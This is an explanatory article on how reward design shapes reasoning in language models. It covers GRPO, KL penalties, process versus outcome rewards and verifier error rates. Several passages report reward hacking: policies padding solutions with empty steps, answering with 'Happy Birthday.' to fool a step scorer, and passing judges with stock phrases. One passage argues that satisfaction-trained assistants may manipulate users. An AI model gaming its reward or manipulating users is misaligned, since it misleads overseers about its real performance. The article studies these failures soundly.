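# How the choice of reward shapes reasoning, hallucination and trustworthiness in language models

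## What is a reward, and how does training on it change a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of existing text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is the *reward*. Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, because it is in effect a rule for choosing the next token, and they call the model before this stage the *base model*.

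Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call reward modelling "a central architect of reasoning alignment". In their view, it shapes what a model learns, how well the learning generalises and whether people can trust the output. They base this view on a survey of more than 250 papers, not on any single experiment. Such an experiment is hard to run, they explain, because the effect of a reward is mixed with the effects of the learning algorithm, the training data and the way of sampling answers, so a better benchmark score may reflect some quirk of the pipeline. Their literature search stopped in April 2025, and much of the work that tries to separate these effects is newer. The rival view is that the base model, the data and the tests matter at least as much as the reward. This section starts with the training loop because it shows where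 the reward enters and what enters with it.

### The training loop

In a simplified training step, the trainer picks a prompt, such as a competition maths problem, and the policy writes several answers to it. Each answer gets a number. For each answer, the algorithm works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that answer more probable. It then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the answer's number, or in the opposite direction if the number is negative. The updated policy then gets the next prompt.

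Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive this rule from the goal of maximising expected reward, which is the average reward over every answer the policy might write, weighted by how likely it is to write it. Nobody can sum over every possible answer. A standard identity gets around the problem by turning the gradient of that average into something a trainer can estimate from a handful of samples:

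gradient of E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) × gradient of log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, R(y) its reward and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer.

The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier. The algorithm needs only the score, not how it was produced, so the scorer can be a compiler, a crowd worker or another language model. For the same reason, the policy gets no information about *why* an answer scored well. In the simplest case, a single reward also applies to the whole answer, so if a solution contains an error in its third line but still reaches the right result, training makes the error more probable along with everything else.

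There is a further limit, and it already puts some pressure on the thesis of Pan and colleagues: a reward can act only on answers that the policy actually writes. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained small open models to produce one particular film quotation, with a reward for an output that contained it and none for an output that did not. Qwen2-7B started out producing the quotation about 3.5% of the time. It made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models had the same reward, and what differed was the starting point. (They also differ in size, and the task is a toy, so the result illustrates the mechanism and says little about frontier models.)

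### Comparing answers within a group

Raw reward makes a poor multiplier. On an easy prompt nearly every answer scores 1, and the algorithm would push all of them up without learning which was better. So it uses the *advantage*, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network to supply the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

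advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65 and that of each failure −0.38, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer in the group.

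If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.43 when two of eight succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail.

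Unanimous groups are common. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. The trainer's choice of problems therefore determines how often the reward has any effect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight very hard and very easy problems carry.

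### The KL penalty

Trainers rarely started out by maximising reward alone. The usual objective subtracts a charge for moving away from a reference model, π₀, normally the model at the start of reinforcement learning:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to π₀'s. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, a correct answer earned 10 points and the final 8-billion-parameter model used a β of 0.05. An answer ten times as probable under the policy as under π₀ would then lose 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 points, which is small compared with the 10 points for a correct answer.

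The penalty is meant to keep the language fluent and limit the damage from a flawed reward. In *Tulu 3*, when β was lowered, the model drifted further from its starting point and its average score across the whole test suite typically fell. The reward covered only one skill, so it did not penalize losses in the others.

Since then the penalty has shrunk. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. A year later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave 0.001. Its trainers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer tied the policy to a fixed model. Some later recipes omit the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Without the penalty, the policy is freer to change in whatever way raises the reward.

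### Where the reward comes from

**Human preferences.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. The method dates from 2017. Researchers applied it to summarisation and similar tasks from 2019, and by 2022 it was the standard way of turning a language model into an assistant. The usual training loss rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

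P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

loss = −log P(the preferred answer wins)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, it predicts an 88% chance of that preference and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores two points lower. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. This suits GRPO, which compares answers anyway. A language model can also supply the preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged, four times per pair, with the order of the answers assigned at random.

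**Verifiers.** A *verifier* checks an output against a reference answer, a test suite or a proof. *Tulu 3* named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular two months later. Its precursor, R1-Zero, was trained with one reward for accuracy and an equally weighted one for following the required format. To assess accuracy, a rule compared the final answers to maths problems with the known ones, and tests checked programs. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Verifiers are limited to problems whose answers are already known, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language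 Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

**Judges with rubrics.** An essay or a piece of medical advice has no answer key, but a *judge*, a language model that grades outputs, can score it against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming a dangerous drug interaction, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and 2 for plain language. An answer that names the interaction in plain language but doesn't advise a visit earns 7. Shan and Shao trace the idea to Constitutional AI (2022), which applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt. Many newer methods use a new rubric written for each prompt.

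An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* scores the individual steps, so a solution can lose points for a bad step even if its final answer is correct. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tested, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. A person or an automated system has to supply the step scores, and this takes the most work.

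**The policy itself.** The policy can answer a problem many times and treat its most frequent answer as correct. If five of eight attempts give 12, those five get an advantage of about +0.77, whether or not 12 is right. This majority vote needs no answer key, but the policy can raise its reward by giving the same answer more often. Other methods reward confidence, such as the probability the policy assigns to a reference answer.

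Real training runs mix these sources. The second reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems, reward models for general requests, and a bonus for not switching languages while reasoning.

### Intended reward, emitted reward and reward hacking

Each of these scorers is a proxy for what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier gives. A *false positive* is a wrong output that earns the reward, and a *false negative* is a right output that does not, such as "0.5" when a checker that compares strings expects "1/2". The designer must also choose what to reward. A correct answer reached through a faulty argument is a false positive if the designer wants sound reasoning, but not if the designer wants only the answer.

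*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) contains an unusually clear example of a training reward that differs from the true reward. The task is a multiple-choice knowledge test in which some questions come with a hint pointing to one of the options. On those questions, the training reward is given for the hinted option, while the true reward is always given for the correct one. Whenever the hint is wrong, a policy that follows it receives the full training reward for a wrong answer.

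*Reward hacking* is raising the emitted reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the underlying condition. A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though cleaning the kitchen still brings no reward. An incomplete reward can therefore be unhackable if what it leaves out never outweighs what it includes.

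Unlike the robot, which either cleans a room or does not, a language model chooses at random, with probabilities that training can adjust almost continuously. For policies of this kind, Skalse and colleagues prove a much stricter condition: two reward functions avoid hackability only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. So practically any imperfect reward for a language model is hackable in principle, but the definition only requires that a bad pair of policies exist somewhere, and training may never go near it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) moves closer to practice by defining hacking as ending up with less true reward than a base policy had. This definition would miss a policy that learns to fool its grader while staying exactly as competent as before.

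In a real run, a false positive matters only if the policy produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive *exploitable*. GRPO has no safeguard against this. If one of the two "correct" answers in the group of eight had been wrong but passed the checker, it would have received the same +1.73 as the one that was right. DeepSeek's researchers had seen enough of this problem that they did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

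The problem is hard to notice during training because the training loop records only the reward that the scorer emits. Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observes that outside mathematics and code nobody measures how far the scorer is from the true objective, so a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or exploiting the scorer. Gandhudi treats the checkers in mathematics and code as exact, but the "0.5" case shows that they also make mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, conclude more generally, from a mathematical analysis, that what a trainer can observe during RLVR is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. They propose auditing some of the answers to see whether they are actually correct and feeding the results back into training. In their experiments, this reduced the accepted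 errors and increased the share of correct answers.

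## Is it better to reward the final answer or the steps that lead to it?

An outcome reward gives a solution full credit if the final answer is correct, so it reinforces any wrong steps along with the right ones. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly works out that he uses six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

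If one mistake in a twenty-step solution leads to a wrong answer, an outcome reward penalizes the nineteen correct steps too. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) add in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most attempts at hard problems contain an error, so a reward that only marks an attempt as wrong gives little information for training. A process reward can show where the error is. Whether this helps in practice depends on who or what scores the steps and how the algorithm combines the scores.

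### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and also the "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. One model learned by reinforcement learning from final answers. Another imitated human-written solutions. With a majority vote over 96 samples, their final-answer errors were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%. (The annotators often disagreed, and the plausible ranges for the two trace errors overlap.)

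This comparison is between reinforcement learning and imitation, so more than the reward differs. In a cleaner comparison from the same results, the researchers took the model that had imitated human solutions and trained it further with three different rewards. The first was a check of the final answer. The second came from an outcome reward model, which had learned to predict whether the answer would be right. The third came from a process reward model, which had learned from human marks on each step. After a reward model had picked the best samples, the trace errors were 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8% respectively, so the choice of reward made no visible difference for a policy that already reasoned in a human way. It did matter for a policy that had seen only five worked examples in its prompt, where trace error was 12.4% after training on the answer check and 5.5% after training on the outcome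 reward model.

Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers also improved the steps. This outcome reward model agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer, but they warn that the result may apply only to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

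Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, moved to the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and collected far more human labels. Their labellers marked each step of solutions by a GPT-4-based model as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among solutions, without reinforcement learning. Choosing from 1,860 solutions to each problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained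 on identical solutions, using the large process reward model as the labeller. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

This is strong evidence about picking answers from a fixed set, but training is different because the model changes its solutions to get higher scores. For a while, people read the evidence as applying to both. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models rank candidate answers better than outcome reward models but do not beat them in online reinforcement learning. They think the likely reason is that too little training data leaves the step scores noisy.

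### Where step labels come from

Human marking is expensive and prone to error. For its PRM800K dataset, OpenAI accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of trial questions. Even so, Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong.

**Monte Carlo estimation** does without human markers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which the right answer is reachable. They cut a solution off after the step in question, let a language model complete it N times, and count how many completions end in the known answer:

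soft label = (completions that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches it, otherwise 0

If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80, and *SCAN* (2025) names heavy computation and label noise as the method's two main problems. The computation can be reduced by looking only for the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that OmegaPRM does this by binary search, testing the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on.

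More completions would reduce the noise, but the method would still estimate the chance of success from a given point rather than whether the step is correct. Suppose a policy proves a useful lemma on an olympiad problem, but the completing model is too weak to finish from there. All eight completions fail, and the method labels a correct step as bad. Or suppose the policy makes an arithmetic slip and one completion happens to repair it. With hard labels, the slip is then marked as good. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model should assess the current step, whereas Monte Carlo labels train a *value model*, which predicts the result.

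**Judges** read the steps and mark them directly, but they let errors through. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, had a 72-billion-parameter model label the same 860,000 solutions that they had labelled by Monte Carlo. A reward model trained on the judge's labels passed at least about 95% of the sound solutions in each of four test sets, but found the first error in only 22% to 44% of the flawed ones.

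They compared the three kinds of label on two tests. In the first, the reward model has to find the first wrong step in a solution, and the score balances accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. In the second, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error | Picking one of eight |
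|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking reverses from one test to the other, though the differences in the last column are small and a plain majority vote (66.2%) beats all three there. The reversal makes sense because some solutions reach the right answer through bad steps, more of them as problems get harder, and a reward model that marks these down loses points on a test that scores only answers. Anyone who develops process reward models against the picking test is therefore selecting for ones that behave like outcome reward models. In four public process reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last step, which contains the answer, got the lowest score in over 40% of solutions.

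To fix this, they kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest was still much better at finding errors than one trained on Monte Carlo labels alone.

### Adding up the scores, or taking the worst

Once every step has a score, the algorithm has to turn the scores into credit. The standard objective in reinforcement learning adds them up, and Pan and colleagues write the objective for step rewards this way in their survey. Suppose a sound step scores 0.5 and a bad one −1. A step that only restates the question or announces what comes next contains no error, so a scorer that looks for errors may give it 0.5 too, and a policy can then raise its total by adding such steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a separate "OK" class for correct but redundant steps, while Lightman and colleagues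 got their best results by counting neutral steps as good.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps, right answer | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Three sound steps and one bad, wrong answer | 0.5 | −1 |
| The same wrong solution with six restatements added | 3.5 | −1 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong solution beats the right one. Under the minimum, padding gains nothing.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE on this idea. When people use a process reward model to pick answers, they commonly rate a solution by its worst step, and PURE carries the habit over to training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit. Later steps get zero:

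summed credit for step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(n)

minimum credit for step t = min(r(t), …, r(n)) up to the worst step, and 0 after it

In practice, PURE approximates this by giving lower scores more weight, which leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. The paper works through a real solution with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of which are wrong. Summed credit made the planning steps more probable and the wrong calculations less probable, so the model could raise its reward fastest by planning and never calculating. Minimum credit made all nine steps less probable, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

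Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed credit and with minimum credit, using the same process reward model and the same 8,000 or so problems. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average over five maths benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With minimum credit, the average rose to 49.3. This is very strong evidence that reward design can decide whether a run succeeds. It is much weaker evidence that step rewards beat answer checks, because training with a plain answer check reached 48.3, though step rewards with minimum credit reached a similar score in about 30% as many training steps.

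Combining minimum credit with an answer check on a tenth of the problems gave the best average score, 53.3. Nearly all of its lead comes from one small test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two methods each scored 60. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45 and 46. The combination also did best on two other Qwen models, by two to three points, so it probably does help, though by less than the 53.3 average suggests.

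Minimum credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. By step 270, the policy trained on step scores alone was answering maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, and a polite opening contains no mistake, whether or not a solution follows. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems stopped this. However, in a run with the step rewards doubled, the answer check began to accept some long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

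### Potential-based shaping

There is also a way to add up step scores that makes padding worthless by construction. It comes from a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, long before anyone trained language models this way. Give every partial solution s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, for instance an estimate of the chance of success from there. A step that takes the solution from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

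γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future reward, here set to 1. A finished answer has a potential of zero. When the steps are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, and what remains is

total reward = R − Φ(prompt)

with R the reward for the final answer. All answers to one prompt share the same Φ(prompt), so their ranking depends on R alone.

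Suppose the estimated chance of success starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6 and then 0.7 over two sound steps. A bad third step lowers it to 0.1, and the solution ends with a wrong answer. The three steps earn +0.1, +0.1 and −0.6, and the end of the solution adds −0.1, for a total of −0.5. If the third step instead raises the estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 and the answer is correct, the steps earn +0.1, +0.1 and +0.2, and the end adds −0.9 plus 1 for the answer, for a total of +0.5. The two totals differ by exactly 1, as they would without shaping, but the penalty for the bad step now falls on that step. A restatement doesn't change the estimate, so it earns nothing. Even if a naive estimator raises the estimate with every restatement, the policy loses that gain when the solution ends.

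The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policies are best, however poor the estimates are. It doesn't guarantee faster learning, and shaping can't correct flaws in the original reward. If the answer check rewards "2 days in a day", the shaped version does too. The step rewards also no longer cancel if a trainer clips them or drops the negative ones. Ordinary process scores, which give 0.5 for each sound step, are not differences in potential, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Liu and colleagues describe some newer methods that come closer by labeling a step according to how much it changes the success rate of sampled completions.

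### Step scores as the training reward

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models for R1 and, as Cheng and colleagues note, listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. The R1 report gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels do not scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned step scorer ends up hacking it, so the scorer has to be retrained, which complicates the whole pipeline. This carries some weight because R1 was a frontier-scale model at the time, but DeepSeek published no comparison to support the decision.

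Experiments since then support the third reason. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that a policy can exploit regularities in a process reward model that are unrelated to good reasoning. In their own test, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, they used a process reward model to reward the whole answer, and the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, who trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model and then rephrased its answers. Rephrasing should not change the logic, but it removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a good part of what the policy had learned was a way of writing. The same process reward model had earlier withstood gradient-based attacks designed to fool it.

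Step rewards have also worked. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO. Step rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. Both rewards came from learned models, however. They did not run PPO with a plain answer check, which a trainer would use today on problems with known answers.

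Step scores are more promising when they are used only where the answer check gives no signal. *VeriGate* uses the process reward model only for groups in which every attempt fails, from which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. An attempt that goes wrong at the sixth step can then get a higher reward than one that goes wrong at the first, which gives the policy some direction on problems it cannot yet solve. If any attempt in the group succeeds, the answer check sets the reward instead, so a wrong attempt with stylish steps can never outrank a correct one. According to Gupta and Joshi, this avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the process reward model was the main reward. On problems that it never solves, a policy could presumably still learn to raise its step scores without reasoning better.

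### Proofs and proof checkers

In a proof, the steps are the answer, so there is no final number to compare. One option is to train a model to grade the whole proof, as DeepSeek did in DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025). The grader gave each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound with minor gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Because a grader can invent faults, a second model checked whether the reported faults were real. The system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is the strongest evidence so far for rewarding reasoning with a learned model, although the grader itself needed a good deal of supervision.

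The other option is a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, tests every inference. In form this is an outcome reward, since the proof passes or fails as a whole. But it passes only if every step is valid, so the nonsense about days would earn nothing, and padding does not help. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes *learned* step scorers, which bring back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that RLVR had removed, from *programmatic* ones, which check a step against a stated rule. Its own method checks the steps of a program using the types that each building block declares. This needs no step labels, but it covers only the properties that such a rule can express.

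Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a problem about whole numbers greater than 3 and less than 5 is mistranslated as one about numbers greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is provable, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem. Faults of this kind are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks in which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some of the faulty statements had conditions that nothing could meet, as in this example, and others were impossible to prove.

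The gap is wider when a model does the translating during training. JURY-RL, another system in Gupta and Joshi's survey, takes the policy's most frequent answer to a problem, translates the claim that it is correct into Lean, and tests the answer by trying to prove that claim. About 84.5% of the answers that pass are right, and the rest are wrong despite a valid proof. Even so, policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on the true answers. In one case, their averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56, respectively.

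### Which reward for which task

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues proposed rewarding the outcome where a reliable and complete measure of it exists, and the process elsewhere. This rule has held up well. Competition problems with numerical answers and programs with thorough tests have such a measure. For these tasks, nobody has shown that scoring the steps produces a clearly better policy than simply checking the outcome, and step scores are safest to use on problems where every attempt fails. Outcome rewards also suit tasks where people can measure a good result but could not say how to reach it. Uesato and colleagues' example is chip layout, where power use and area are easy to measure but experts would find each move hard to judge.

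If people will use the reasoning itself, as a pupil uses a worked solution, training needs to reward the steps as well as the answer. For mathematics that can be stated formally, a proof checker provides the strongest reward available, provided that someone who knows the subject checks the formal statement. For informal proofs, the reward has to come from a trained grader.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that when agents browse, write files or deal with customers, the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers estimate it from the eventual outcome. This loses one of the main advantages of process rewards. Uesato and colleagues argue that an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction has an incentive to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, while an assistant whose individual actions people approve or reject gains nothing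 from changing their later opinions. Monte Carlo labels cannot offer that protection because they score a step by the outcome it leads to, so a manipulative step gets a high label if it raises satisfaction.

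## How accurate does a reward have to be?

A verifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. In experiments, a policy's final accuracy does not reliably match that of the verifier that trains it. Some policies learn almost as well as usual when researchers reverse the reward on 40% of the questions, while others lose nearly all their ability when trained with a verifier that made few mistakes at the start. The outcome depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to produce the mistakes that earn a reward.

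### How often verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and collected the reported rates. At least 99% of the answers that mathematics checkers accept are right, but on average the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. Settings matter a great deal, since four configurations of popular maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Some checkers are too lenient, such as one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

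Unit tests err in the other direction, accepting wrong code because a few tests can miss a bug. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of models fell by up to 19% to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, an attacker that kept revising its attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The exception is tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites, about 62% of which were defective and rejected the reference solution.

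Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges even approve responses that contain no solution. When the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, three models from 2024 still accepted it at average rates of 80.6% (Llama-3-70B), 14.6% (GPT-4o) and 6.0% (o1).

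Some learned verifiers are strict rather than lenient. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found that AceMath-7B-RM, a maths reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model for code, accepted 53% of wrong programs. They made the wrong answers by altering right ones, so the rates may differ on a policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends less on a verifier's family than on what it checks and who built it.

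### Why random errors only weaken the signal

Suppose that a verifier's errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance ρ₊ of earning the reward and every right answer has the same chance ρ₋ of missing it, whatever the answer looks like. Let r\* be the reward the designer intends, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer then earns ρ₊ on average and a right answer earns 1 − ρ₋. One formula covers both cases:

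E[emitted reward] = ρ₊ + J × r\*

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Statisticians call J *Youden's index*. It is the share of right answers that the verifier rewards minus the share of wrong answers that it rewards. The other term, ρ₊, is the same for every answer, so it is also part of the group average, and it disappears when the algorithm subtracts that average:

E[emitted reward − group average] = J × (r\* − average r\*)

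On average, then, random errors leave the direction of the update alone and multiply its size by J.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. A right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. If the policy solves the problem a quarter of the time, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275. A right answer therefore earns 0.525 more than average, and a wrong one 0.175 less. With a perfect verifier these differences would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the verifier's errors shrink both to 70% of their full size.

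A single group can still push the model towards a wrong answer. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them earns the reward anyway, and if only one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. But the next mistaken reward goes to some other wrong answer, so these pushes largely cancel over many groups, while the pushes towards right answers add up.

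GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which noise changes. El Mansouri and colleagues show that this multiplies the update by a further factor, the standard deviation of the true rewards over that of the noisy ones. In the example it is 0.433 / 0.447, so 68% of the signal survives instead of 70%. Noise costs more on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the same error rates leave only about 45% of the signal. (Both figures assume a large group.)

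Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how J affects a whole training run. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards the same final level as with a perfect verifier, but more slowly. At J = 0.5, for instance, training needs about twice as many steps. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit-test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

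| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J has the effect the theory predicts. The stronger claim, that noise only slows learning, remains open because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

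The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because the reward reinforces different answers in each. The policy initially solved about one problem in eight, so with 70% false positives, more than four in five rewarded answers were wrong. The run with 70% false negatives rewarded few answers, but all of them were right.

### How much noise training tolerates

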